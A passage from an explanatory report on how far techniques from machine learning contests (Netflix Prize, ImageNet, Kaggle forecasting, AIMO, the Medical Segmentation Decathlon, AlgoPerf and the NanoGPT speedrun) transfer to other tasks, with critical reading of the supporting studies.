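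However, nearly all the models did worse at certain institutions. The best model failed badly on some patients, both at hospitals that had supplied training data and at hospitals that hadn't. In one case, it labelled the signs of a different disease as swelling around the tumour. The leading models scored about the same at any one institution, and the differences between institutions were much larger. A hospital's own patients and scanners would therefore affect its results more than which of the leading models it chose.

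Zenk and colleagues organised a contest specifically on generalising to new hospitals, but only five teams submitted models for it. The other 36 models came from an earlier contest on the same task, which included the top six. Only one of the models whose methods Zenk and colleagues describe was designed to adapt to a change in the data.

### What separates the successes from the failures?

These contests differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but their results rule out some simple explanations. A large training set is not enough, since the deepfake contest had far more examples than PANDA and a much worse result. The number of sources doesn't explain the pattern either. The wheat entrants had training data from five institutions and the PANDA entrants from two, yet the PANDA models did better on data from other places.

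How far the new data differ from the training data probably matters more. Pathologists in different countries grade prostate cancer in much the same way. When the European and American specialists graded each other's biopsies, the panels agreed at about 0.94. Wheat fields vary in light, plant variety, growth stage and density, and some of the collections added later contained conditions that the training photographs barely covered. David and colleagues recommend testing on at least 10 to 15 contrasting sources, because with only four or so, a model can do well by suiting those particular places.

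Unlike tumours, deepfakes are made by people who can deliberately evade a detector, by switching to new software or distorting a video until the detector misses it. The organisers tried to imitate this with filters, overlaid images and changes in frame rate. After the contest, researchers at three universities attacked the winning models and, according to Meta AI, found ways to make them miss fakes and flag genuine videos. A detector that scores well on today's internet videos might therefore not do so for long.

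Fakes would also be rarer in use. Half of the private test clips were deepfakes, but Dolhansky and colleagues note that the proportion among real videos may be less than one in a million. At one in a million, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine videos would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every fake it caught.

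## Which techniques from Kaggle and other prediction contests came into general use?

Matrix factorisation, convolutional networks and boosted trees all became popular after doing well in prediction contests, and people still use them widely. Researchers had invented each core technique before the contest that made it famous, but entrants improved it, showed that it worked on a hard problem, or released good free software for it. Methods that entrants built only to gain the last few places on the leaderboard, such as blends of hundreds of models, seem to have spread much less.

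### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix released about 100 million of its customers' film ratings and asked entrants to predict ratings it had withheld. It scored entries by root-mean-square error, roughly the typical distance in stars between a predicted rating and the real one. Netflix's own system had an error of 0.9525, and to win the prize, entrants had to reduce that by 10%, to about 0.857.

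The best-known method from the contest is matrix factorisation. Imagine a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film. About 99% of the cells are empty, because most customers have rated only a few films. Matrix factorisation fills them in by giving every customer and every film a short list of numbers:

predicted rating = overall average + customer's offset + film's offset + (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ)

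The offsets allow for generous customers and popular films. The *p* numbers describe the customer's tastes, and the *q* numbers describe the film. Nobody decides in advance what they mean. The program starts with random numbers, predicts a rating it already has, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times for all the known ratings. One pair of numbers might end up representing something like violence. If the film has 0.5 for violence, a customer with 0.8 gets a prediction 0.4 stars higher, and a customer with −0.8 gets one 0.4 stars lower.

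The Netflix Prize publicised matrix factorisation, which researchers had already used for recommendations, and produced a more practical version of it. In December 2006, an entrant writing as Simon Funk published a simple way to fit the model using only the known ratings, and many other teams adopted it.

Netflix put two methods from its prize contest into use, matrix factorisation and a type of neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. According to Netflix's account, quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million*, a blend of the two had an error of 0.88, which achieved about three quarters of the improvement that eventually won the prize. Netflix's engineers had to rework both methods because the entrants had built them for 100 million ratings, when the company had more than 5 billion, and because the original versions could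 not adapt as customers added ratings.

The entry that won the Netflix Prize in 2009, from three merged teams, blended hundreds of models to reach an error of 0.8567. Netflix never used the full blend. It tested some of the new methods, but the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort", according to the company's statement in FlowingData's *why 1m netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012). By then Netflix was also moving from DVDs to streaming and needed different kinds of recommendations.

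Blending wins contests because different models make partly different mistakes. If two models are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.95, the average of their predictions has an error about 1.3% lower than either model's. On Netflix's scale, that is about 0.01 stars, a difference that a customer would hardly notice but that could change the order of the leaderboard. Bell (2009), in *The Million Dollar Programming Prize*, recalls that the teams in fifth and sixth place merged and jumped to second. Two other rivals then merged and tied with Bell's team.

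Smaller blends can be worth running, like the two-model ensemble that NOAA uses for magnetic storms. Organisers also sometimes simplify a winning model before using it. Lipstein reports that DrivenData and its partners did this with the top model from a contest on identifying animals in camera-trap footage, and that the resulting tool has processed more than a million images and videos.

The Netflix dataset was also valuable in itself. It was several orders of magnitude larger than the datasets machine learning researchers had been used to, and according to *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Engineering & Science, 2010), the size of the data was a more important feature of the contest than the size of the prize.

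### AlexNet and the later ImageNet winners

AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, is a convolutional network, a type of neural network that slides small filters across a picture. Each filter responds to a pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine these patterns into larger ones, such as a wheel or an eye. The network learns its filters from examples, whereas most earlier systems used features that people had designed.

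Convolutional networks date from around 1980, and banks were using them to read cheques in the 1990s. AlexNet's developers trained a much larger one on 1.2 million labelled pictures, using graphics processors to make the training fast enough. They also used dropout, which members of the same research group had described a few months earlier. The contest therefore publicised two techniques that its entrants had not invented for it. The organisers deserve some of the credit for AlexNet's success, because they supplied the very large labelled dataset that a network of that size needs.

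A Kaggle contest the following year suggests that convolutional networks had a smaller advantage when there was less data. Its 56 teams had to identify which of seven expressions a face showed, using about 36,000 small photographs. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013) reports that the top three teams all used convolutional networks. The winner was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the best entry with hand-designed features. A convolutional network in which only the last layer was trained reached 60%, and an ensemble of such networks reached 65.5%, so much of the score on this task didn't depend on learning good filters.

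ResNet, which Microsoft researchers used to win the 2015 ImageNet contest, has a better claim than AlexNet to being a contest invention. It adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so the block only has to learn a correction to its input. This makes very deep networks much easier to train, and most large neural networks now use it, including language models. The researchers published the method around the time they won. But ImageNet was also the field's main benchmark by then, so they might well have developed ResNet and tested it on ImageNet without a contest.

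Adoption doesn't show how much each improvement on ImageNet helped with other tasks. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt found that a better ImageNet score was an unreliable guide to results on practical datasets, some of which came from Kaggle contests. Data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the pictures, for example with different colours or crops, helped on some tasks where newer networks didn't.

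Every network in the comparison had been trained on ImageNet, so the study measures only the benefit of using a better-ranked network. Its findings are not evidence against convolutional networks or against training on ImageNet first.

### Boosted trees

Companies keep much of their data in tables, for example with a row for each day in each shop and columns for the price, the weekday and whether there was a promotion. For tables like this, the most successful technique on Kaggle has been gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. A decision tree asks a few yes-or-no questions about the columns and then gives a number. Boosting builds the trees one after another:

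1. Predict the average for every row.
2. Calculate how far each prediction is from the right answer.
3. Build a small tree that predicts these errors from the columns.
4. Add a fraction of the tree's output, such as a tenth, to the predictions.
5. Return to step 2, and repeat hundreds or thousands of times.

Gradient boosting computes Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + η·hₘ(x), where Fₘ(x) is the prediction for row x after m trees, hₘ is the newest tree and η is the fraction of its prediction that is added. When the score is not a squared error, each tree predicts the direction in which the predictions should move to improve the score. This direction comes from a gradient, which gives the method its name.

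Suppose a shop sells 130 loaves on promotion days, 90 on other days, and 100 on average. The first tree might split only on whether there is a promotion, and output +30 or −10. If η is 0.1, the predictions become 103 and 99. After 20 trees that all use this split, they are about 126 and 91. In practice, other trees would split on other columns, such as the weekday. The small steps limit the damage from any one tree that has fitted noise.

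Decision trees suit tables well. A tree only checks whether a value is above or below some threshold, so it doesn't matter that one column is in dollars and another in degrees. Trees can also ignore useless columns and find useful combinations of columns, such as a promotion on a Saturday. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, add that a tree can split on the date to deal with a sudden change in sales, or on group averages to learn from similar products. But a single pixel in a photograph means very little, and convolutional networks do much better on images.

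The trees' main weakness is with trends. Their outputs come from averages of past data, so if sales grow beyond anything in the training set, the predictions stay too low. The winner of a 2015 contest to forecast sales at Rossmann, a German drugstore chain, dealt with this by adding a separate linear model of the trend.

Researchers developed boosting in the 1990s, and the statistician Jerome Friedman published gradient boosting around 2000. Gradient boosting became much more popular after 2014, when Tianqi Chen, then a doctoral student, released XGBoost, a fast and free program that implements it. That year, Kaggle hosted a contest on separating simulated signs of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, from background events. Chen shared XGBoost with the other entrants, many of whom used it. The winner used an ensemble of neural networks, but the organisers gave Chen and a teammate a special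 award.

XGBoost then spread quickly on Kaggle. Five of the six top-25 teams that described their methods in the Rossmann contest used boosted trees. According to *Kaggle Chronicles*, XGBoost dominated contest code from 2015 to 2017, after which entrants moved to neural networks and to LightGBM, a faster boosting program from Microsoft. LightGBM was part of the winning ensemble in a 2018 contest on grocery sales at the Ecuadorian chain Corporación Favorita. The winner of M5, the 2020 contest on Walmart's sales, averaged several LightGBM models. Bojer and Meldgaard predicted before M5 that boosted trees would do well and that ensembles would take the top places.

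Kaggle publicised these boosted-tree programs, but entrants did more original work in adapting them to forecasting. The Rossmann winner added columns for moving averages of sales, sales in different promotion periods, and the number of days until the next holiday or promotion. Entrants in later contests on groceries and restaurant visits used the same approach. When Bojer and Meldgaard wrote their review, they knew of no research that combined boosted trees with these strategies. Moving averages are an old idea, but this way of using them with boosted trees may well have come from contests.

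Neural networks also transferred between contests. The network that came sixth in a 2017 contest on Wikipedia traffic became part of the winning ensemble in the Favorita contest. The two contests had similar tasks, so this is weaker evidence of transfer than success on a very different task would be. However, Bojer and Meldgaard note that forecasters at Google and Amazon have also found machine learning methods better than traditional ones on this kind of data.

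### What do winning entries consist of?

Researchers usually need something new to publish a paper, so they spend their effort tuning methods they invented themselves. Goodfellow and colleagues, who ran three Kaggle contests in 2013, point out that contestants use whatever they think will win, even if it is old or someone else's. A contest can therefore draw attention to good methods that researchers have neglected.

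In one of the three contests, 218 teams had to classify scrambled pictures of house numbers without being told what the data were. They received 1,000 labelled examples and 130,000 unlabelled ones. The winner used sparse filtering, a method that takes little compute and that researchers had considered good but not the best. The runner-up independently rediscovered a 2004 technique that pushes a model to make confident predictions on unlabelled examples, and wrote a paper calling it pseudo-labelling. All three winners of the wheat contest used this technique in 2020.

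Goodfellow and colleagues also highlighted sparse filtering and the training objective that won the facial expression contest, but neither has become a standard tool. Only one of the three methods they highlighted has clearly lasted, and the entrant who used it was not the first to invent it.

Their third contest produced the most extreme example of task-specific engineering. Teams had to choose which of two sets of words described a picture, and the wrong choice was always the right answer for another picture in the test set. Teams could therefore assign the descriptions so that each was used once, instead of judging each picture separately. With this trick, even a weak model scored 100%, and three teams tied with perfect scores. The trick would not help someone label a single photograph.

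*Kaggle Chronicles* used a language model to list the techniques in 4,419 competition write-ups, mostly by top-ranking teams. The most common included LightGBM, data augmentation, ensembles, and EfficientNet, a convolutional network that Google published in 2019. Several other common techniques, such as ResNet and Google's language model BERT, also came from research groups. A mention doesn't prove that a technique helped, because teams also describe what failed. But the list suggests that top teams take most of their models from published research and do much of their own work in choosing, training and combining them.

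Bojer and Meldgaard's results give some idea of how much this extra work adds. They compared the entries in six forecasting contests with the better of two very simple forecasts, which repeat either the latest value or the value from the same point in the last season. The table shows how much lower the errors of the winner and of the entry in 50th place were:

| Contest | Winner | 50th place |
|---|---|---|
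| Walmart store sales (2014) | 27% | 11% |
| Walmart sales in extreme weather (2015) | 30% | 25% |
| Rossmann (2015) | 74% | 71% |
| Wikipedia traffic (2017) | 27% | 18% |
| Corporación Favorita (2018) | 60% | 59% |
| Restaurant visits (2018) | 27% | 25% |

In four of the six contests, the 50th-place entry achieved more than 80% of the winner's improvement over the baseline. Most of the gain in those contests came from things that many teams did. Teams discuss their methods on Kaggle's forums during a contest, so some lower-placed teams may have copied ideas from better ones. The baseline is also weak, and the share of the gain unique to the winner would look larger against a stronger one.

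The first Walmart contest is an exception. The winner looked for seasonal patterns shared by the shops and used them to remove noise from each shop's sales before forecasting with standard methods. Other forecasters could use this idea. The winner also combined several models, but the best of them would have won alone. In the Rossmann contest, an ensemble did only about 5% better than the winner's best single model. Bojer and Meldgaard think a company would probably do better to use the single model in both cases.

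Some of the most valuable work was adjusting the data for holidays. All of the top eight teams in the first Walmart contest shifted the sales figures so that holidays lined up from year to year. In the restaurant contest, some entrants treated public holidays as Saturdays, which helped considerably because the training data covered a major holiday period only once. These adjustments should help other shops and restaurants, but they have no obvious use outside forecasting.

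### AI agents that carry skills between contests

If experience from one contest helps with the next, an AI agent should also improve as it collects notes on what has worked. Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane (2026) tested this in *Why Solve It Twice?* on 22 old Kaggle contests from MLE-bench. Their agent wrote down lessons after each contest, and they used a language model to select the ones general enough to reuse. One lesson, for example, was to start with a particular published language model when classifying text.

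On its first attempts, the agent reached medal level in 9 of the 22 contests (40.9%). It then retried the 13 it had failed, using notes from other contests, and reached medal level in 8 of them, bringing the total to 17 (77.3%). The retries also needed about half as many rounds of changes to reach their best score.

This isn't good evidence that the notes helped, because nobody retried the 13 contests without them. Agents' results vary from run to run, so some of the failures would probably have become medals on a retry without the notes. The agent also had between 5 and 59 notes already when it made the first attempts, so those weren't really made without experience.

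Kim and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison on eight contests. The agent reached medal level in all eight with a relevant selection of notes, but in only five with no notes and five with all 159. However, the relevant selection included notes from earlier work on the same contest, so the comparison doesn't test transfer between contests. The eight scores with relevant notes also match the main results to three decimal places, so they may come from the same runs. One of the three failures without notes scored 0.481, where guessing would score about 0.5, which suggests something went wrong in that run. The study therefore doesn't show how much, if anything, the agent gained from other contests.

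Of the 159 notes, 108 applied to a single contest, 46 to one type of data (such as images or text), and five to machine learning in general. This fits the view that most of what entrants learn is specific to the task, although the instructions limited the language model to generalising at most half of the notes.

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad prize

In the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) prize, which runs on Kaggle, AI models try to solve 50 difficult problems with numerical answers. XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds it, required prize winners to publish their code, method, data and model parameters, which makes reuse much easier than it was after the Netflix Prize.

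The first AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize, in 2024, had 1,161 teams, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. Numina solved 29 of the 50 problems with a model trained on a large collection of problems and worked solutions. Numina released the collection, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, later built a training set for reasoning models from an expanded version. Unlike most contest datasets, this one came from the winners rather than the organisers, so its reuse is evidence that part of a winning entry can transfer.

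A team from Nvidia won the second contest in 2025 with 34 correct answers, after training a model on 540,000 problems. The team published its data, its training recipe, and GenSelect, a method in which a model compares several candidate solutions and picks the best. Other developers can use all three to train models for purposes unrelated to the contest.

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports that the top score on the third contest's leaderboard had reached 46 by April 2026. The problems change with each contest, so the scores of 29, 34 and 46 don't measure progress exactly. But much of the recent improvement seems to have come from better general models. Nitarach, an entrant, used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b without further training and averaged 39.3 over 21 runs of the same program.

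Nitarach then tried more than 20 changes, such as telling the model to begin with small cases or to work backwards, and none reliably helped. One prompt scored 41 at first, but 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it. Switching to a smaller version of the model, with the same number of attempts per problem, lowered the score by about 8 points.

Choosing better between answers looks more promising. The organisers found that with 20 attempts per problem, the model produced the right answer at least once on about 45.5 of the 50 problems. Nitarach's best result was 42, partly because the program picked the most common answer, which was sometimes wrong. Nitarach did not test a better way of choosing, but GenSelect addresses this problem.

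*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Nvidia system that scored 30 out of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Three versions of a model write proofs, two of them also check the proofs, and the system revises the most promising ones for up to eight rounds. Ivan Moshkov was also the lead author of the paper on Nvidia's winning AIMO entry, and both projects took training problems from the same online forum.

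This doesn't show that the gold medal came from the contest. Moshkov and colleagues say DeepSeekMath-V2, a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek, inspired their search procedure. Their system also used about 4,800 hours of processor time on six problems, while entrants in the third AIMO contest had five hours on a single processor for all 50. Entrants put a lot of work into fitting a model within that limit, and most of that work would be unnecessary with so much more computing power.

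## Do contests that score one method on many tasks yield more general methods?

Contests that score one method on many tasks have produced at least one very general method, nnU-Net, which kept winning medical imaging contests for years after the one that made it famous. But a contest on a single task can also produce a general method. Muon, which developers now use to train some of the largest language models, became known through speed records for training one small model.

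In an ordinary Kaggle contest, a team can study one dataset for months and build whatever suits it. A many-task contest instead scores a program that takes any training set of the right kind and builds a model from it. In the strictest version, entrants submit the program and the organisers run it, unchanged, on tasks the entrants have never seen. A trick such as treating public holidays as Saturdays doesn't help on a task whose data has no dates. The MineRL organisers retrained entries themselves for a similar reason, and the ARC Prize keeps its test puzzles hidden.

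The first AutoML challenge, in 2015 and 2016, used this design for data in tables. Entrants wrote programs to choose, tune and train a model without human help, and the organisers ran them on new datasets. Auto-sklearn, from Frank Hutter's group at the University of Freiburg, won, and a later version won the next challenge in 2018. Auto-sklearn searches through combinations of standard models and settings, starting with those that worked on similar datasets, and merges the best models it finds into an ensemble. Its developers released it as free software, and it became a common baseline in research on automating machine learning.

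### The Medical Segmentation Decathlon

The Decathlon, held in 2018, was a contest to find one method that could handle any segmentation task (outlining organs or tumours in scans). *The Medical Segmentation Decathlon* (Antonelli, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) describes two phases. In the first, teams received seven tasks, on the brain, heart, hippocampus, liver, lung, pancreas and prostate. The heart task had 20 training scans and the brain task had 484. Some targets were large organs and others were small, faint tumours. Each team had to train the same method on all seven tasks without adjusting any settings by hand.

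Teams that completed the first phase then received three more tasks, on colon cancer, the spleen, and the blood vessels and tumours of the liver. They had to train their method on these tasks without changing it, and could submit results only once. Of the 180 registered teams, 31 completed the first phase and 19 the second.

The organisers lacked the computing power to run the entries, so the teams ran their own methods and submitted the finished outlines. A team could therefore have adjusted its method after seeing the new scans, or retouched the outlines by hand, and the organisers would have had trouble noticing. They did disqualify teams that had opened several accounts to get around the first phase's limit of one submission a day.

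nnU-Net, from a group at the German Cancer Research Center, came first in both phases. The table shows the six teams that led after the known tasks, with median scores on a scale from 0 (no overlap with the expert's outline) to 1 (a perfect match):

| Team | Rank, known tasks | Rank, hidden tasks | Score, known tasks | Score, hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| K.A.V.athlon | 2 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
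| NVDLMED | 3 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Lupin | 4 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| CerebriuDIKU | 5 | 6 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| LS Wang's Group | 6 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The hidden tasks differed in difficulty, so the drop in scores doesn't mean that the methods failed to transfer. The typical entry scored 0.94 on the spleen but only 0.16 on colon cancer, where nnU-Net scored 0.56. The gaps between teams are more informative. The six teams were within 0.04 of each other on the known tasks, but the range was 0.15 on the hidden ones. Hard tasks like colon cancer may explain part of the wider range, but some of these methods were probably less general than they had looked.

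### How nnU-Net sets itself up

nnU-Net does not contain a new kind of network. It uses the U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks a scan to find the large structures and then enlarges it again to draw a precise outline. What its developers added was a way to automate the choices that a specialist makes when applying a U-Net to a new dataset:

1. Measure the training set, including the size of the scans, the distance between neighbouring points, the range of brightness, and whether the scans are CT or MRI.
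2. Prepare the scans by fixed rules. For example, brightness has a physical meaning in CT, so nnU-Net adjusts all CT scans in the same way. In MRI it doesn't, so nnU-Net adjusts each scan separately.
3. Cut the scans into pieces as large as the processor's memory allows, and choose the depth of the network to suit the size of the pieces.
4. Train several versions, some on flat slices and some in three dimensions. Test each by cross-validation, which means training on part of the training set and checking the result on the rest, in rotation. Use the version or combination that does best.
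5. Clean up the outlines, for example by deleting stray fragments, if cross-validation shows that this helps.

People developed the rules after trying many settings on many datasets. The rules depend on properties that every set of scans has, so they still apply to an organ that was not in those datasets.

### nnU-Net after the contest

By its developers' count, nnU-Net, sometimes with small modifications, competed in 53 more tasks in the two years after the Decathlon and won 33 of them. Rival teams also adopted it. Antonelli and colleagues report that nine of the top ten entries in a 2020 contest on COVID-19 lung scans built on nnU-Net. According to *Head and Neck Tumor Segmentation on MRIs*, nnU-Net ensembles took first, second, fourth and fifth place in a 2021 contest on head and neck tumours. The best model in the brain tumour study by Zenk and colleagues also used nnU-Net.

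The Decathlon leaderboard reopened after the contest with all ten tasks public. *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019) reports that nnU-Net's developers refined it using all ten and took first place again. This is weaker evidence of generality than the original win, because they had seen every task by then. nnU-Net lost the lead in October 2020. By April 2021 the leading method searched for a new network design for each task, which takes more computing.

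The most thorough later comparison, *nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024), retrained nnU-Net and newer methods on six datasets. Most of the newer methods did not beat the 2018 version of nnU-Net. On kidney tumour scans, for instance, nnU-Net scored 86.0 out of 100, while four networks based on transformers, the design behind language models, scored between 75.9 and 84.6. One recent method, U-Mamba, did about as well as nnU-Net, but its scores hardly changed when Isensee and colleagues removed its new Mamba layers. Its reported gains had come from an older improvement to the U-Net that its developers had added at the same time.

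MedNeXt, a newer convolutional network, beat the original nnU-Net by about 1.3 points on average but took seven to eight times as long to train. It runs inside nnU-Net's software and relies on the same automatic set-up, as does STU-Net, an enlarged U-Net that won a 2023 contest on a childhood cancer (*A Community Benchmark for the Automated Segmentation of Pediatric Neuroblastoma*). People seem to have kept nnU-Net's set-up rules while replacing its network.

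Isensee and colleagues also tested Auto3DSeg, another self-configuring system, which had won several contests in 2023. With its default settings, all three of its networks scored below the original nnU-Net on all six datasets, so the teams that won with it probably relied heavily on manual adjustment. Isensee and colleagues belong to the group that built nnU-Net, so a comparison by outsiders would be more convincing, but the gaps on some datasets are too large for small differences in tuning to explain.

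Manual work of this kind is common among winners. *Why is the winner the best?* (2023) examined all 80 contests held at two biomedical imaging conferences in 2021. The typical leader of a winning team was a computer scientist with a doctorate, five years of experience in biomedical image analysis and four in deep learning. Highly ranked teams tended to design their methods around the contest's metric and to study the cases where their methods failed. A method designed around one metric may lose its advantage under another. Teams can study failures on any task, although the fixes they find may not transfer. According to the organisers, 43% of the winning methods beat the state of the art, and 11% completely solved the problem.

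### Training algorithms in the AlgoPerf contest

Training a neural network means repeatedly changing its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. The rule for changing them is called a training algorithm or optimiser, and most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced the AlgoPerf benchmark, argues that progress on optimisers had stalled because researchers had no convincing way to compare them.

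AlgoPerf measures how long an optimiser takes to train a network to a target level of performance on fixed hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first AlgoPerf contest, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams. Each entry had to train eight networks, for jobs that included translation, speech recognition, reconstructing MRI scans and predicting clicks on adverts. An entry got no credit for a job if it didn't reach the target in time. In one division, each team fixed a single range of settings in advance for all the jobs, and its entry could try five combinations from that range on each job and keep the fastest. In the other, entries had no separate tuning runs but had three times as long to finish.

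After the teams committed to their entries, the organisers also created six variants of the jobs, for example by changing how a network normalises its signals between layers. An entry that failed on a variant lost its credit for the original job.

The winner of the division with tuning, Distributed Shampoo, took about 28% less time than the baseline on average. The saving ranged from about 5% on one of the speech recognition jobs to 57% on a job involving molecules. It was the fastest entry on only two of the eight jobs, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest. Neither it nor the baseline reliably trained ResNet, an image classifier, and the 28% average treats both as having finished that job at the time limit. Only one entry in the division trained ResNet reliably, and it failed on a speech recognition job, so no entry succeeded on all eight.

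Schedule-Free AdamW won the no-tuning division and was the only entry there to beat the baseline, by about 8%. Most optimisers take smaller steps as training goes on, so users must choose the length of training in advance. Schedule-Free AdamW averages the weights over time instead. It failed on ResNet as well, but on the other seven tasks it was about 10% faster than the tuning division's baseline, which had five attempts at each.

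Both winners did well by being reliable. An entry called CASPR Adaptive had the third-best average speed-up, although it earned credit on only four of the eight jobs. It might have looked like the best optimiser in a contest on just one of those four.

### Were the hidden tasks necessary?

When Kasimbeg and colleagues rescored the tuning division without the held-out variants, only two entries swapped places. They now propose replacing the variants, which took a lot of work and computing, with one or two ordinary jobs. In the Decathlon, too, the ranking on known tasks predicted the ranking on hidden ones well, with a correlation of about 0.85 across the 19 teams.

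One explanation is that it is hard for a single method to fit the quirks of seven or eight varied tasks at once. Another is that entrants didn't try to fit those quirks because they knew hidden tasks were coming. Kasimbeg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and the results can't rule it out, since every team in both contests expected hidden tasks.

The hidden tasks were also fairly close to the known ones. The AlgoPerf variants were the same tasks with small changes, and one of the Decathlon's hidden tasks included liver tumours, which the known liver task had covered. So neither contest is good evidence of how the entries would have done on very different tasks. AlgoPerf did not include a language model like those behind chatbots, although the organisers suggest adding one.

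### Muon's speed records

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open race with no closing date. Entrants train a language model with about 124 million parameters until it predicts web text to a fixed level of accuracy, and the fastest time on eight Nvidia processors is the record. Between 2024 and late 2025, the record fell from 45 minutes to just over two minutes. In October 2024 Keller Jordan, the race's organiser, set a record by replacing AdamW with a new optimiser, Muon, which made training about 35% faster. The next 12 records, set by seven researchers, all used Muon.

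The weights of one layer form a matrix, a grid of numbers. At each step, training produces a second grid of the same size, the gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to reduce the errors. AdamW rescales every number in this grid separately. Muon treats the grid as a whole:

1. Update a running average of the gradients: M ← βM + (1 − β)G, where G is the latest gradient and β is a number such as 0.9.
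2. Break the average down into independent patterns: M = USVᵀ. The matrices U and V describe the patterns, and S contains their strengths.
3. Set every strength to 1, which leaves UVᵀ.
4. Change the weights by a small multiple of the result: W ← W − η·UVᵀ.

A few patterns usually dominate the average. If two patterns have strengths of 10 and 0.1, an ordinary step moves mostly along the first and barely along the second, whereas Muon moves equally along both. Its developers guess that the weak patterns contain rarer things that the network still needs to learn.

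Calculating U and V exactly at every step would take too long. Muon instead shrinks M so that no strength is above 1, then repeatedly applies a formula that pushes all the strengths towards 1 together. In a simple version, a strength *s* becomes 2*s* − 1.5*s*³ + 0.5*s*⁵. Starting from 0.1, five rounds give 0.20, 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and 1.00. The formula needs only matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly. For a typical language model, it adds less than 1% to the computation.

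Researchers had tried equalising the strengths as early as 2015, but without the running average or this fast approximation. The speed races produced the combination, so Muon is more likely to count as a contest invention than AlexNet or XGBoost. It is also closely related to Shampoo, the AlgoPerf winner. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) shows that Shampoo's update becomes exactly UVᵀ if it uses only the latest gradient. The many-task contest and the one-task race therefore favoured the same family of methods.

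### How much does Muon help large models?

The Chinese company Moonshot AI was among the first to try Muon on a much larger model. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot added weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and adjusted the size of the update for each matrix. It then trained a model with 16 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Moonshot later used a variant of Muon for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. DeepSeek chose Muon to make training faster and more stable for its V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), DeepSeek still uses AdamW for a few parts, such as the layers that read in and predict tokens. PyTorch, the most popular software library for neural networks, now includes Muon as a standard option.

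These developers had a lot of money at stake, so their adoption of Muon is strong evidence that it transfers. The size of the benefit is less certain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers, tuning each one carefully. In a recipe that many earlier studies had used as a baseline, changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of the steps, doubled AdamW's speed. Many of the published gains over AdamW had therefore come from a poorly tuned baseline.

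Muon was about 1.3 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The smaller speedup would still save about $900,000 on a training run that costs $10 million with AdamW. If the trend continued, though, the gain would be tiny for the largest models.

Other studies are more favourable. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW on models with 0.1 to 4 billion parameters. That is a speed-up of 1.11 to 1.18 times, close to what Wen and colleagues found for their largest model. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports gains that persist as models grow, as long as settings such as the learning rate are adjusted correctly for model size. Different ways of choosing these settings could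 explain much of the disagreement.

Khona and colleagues, at Nvidia, tested models with up to 72 billion parameters. Muon's advantage grew with the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. This helps large developers, who can split a bigger batch between more processors and finish training sooner. The 72-billion-parameter model averaged higher on coding tests when trained with Muon than with AdamW (63.5% against 59.0%), but lower on mathematics (80.8% against 84.0%). SOAP, an optimiser derived from Shampoo, did slightly better than Muon on a smaller model.

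Researchers also disagree about why Muon works. Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) found in *Muon is Not That Special* that giving the patterns random strengths, or reversing which are strong and which are weak, works as well as making them equally strong, as Muon does.

### Why could a race on one task produce Muon?

The speedrun's only task is a small version of what Moonshot and DeepSeek wanted to do, which was to train transformers to predict the next token. Their models are thousands of times larger, so Muon had to work at a much larger scale, but not on a new kind of problem. Its update rule doesn't depend on the text or the size of the network.

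Each entrant in the race also had to beat the previous record, which other people had already tuned, so it was hard to win just because the baseline was weak. Muon takes slightly longer per step than AdamW, so if a well-tuned AdamW could make as much progress per step, anyone could have taken the record by switching back to it. Entrants also published their code and usually changed only a few things at a time, which makes it much easier to see what caused an improvement than with a typical Kaggle entry.

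Most of what entrants did in the race was less general. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 later improvements, each worth between half a second and four seconds. Some, such as a faster program for one of the main calculations in a transformer, are useful elsewhere, but others look specific to the task. For example, leaving out part of the network's first layer saved about 1.5 seconds, but there is little reason to expect that to help a model with a trillion parameters. Muon is famous because it transferred, so its success doesn't show how often one-task races produce general methods.

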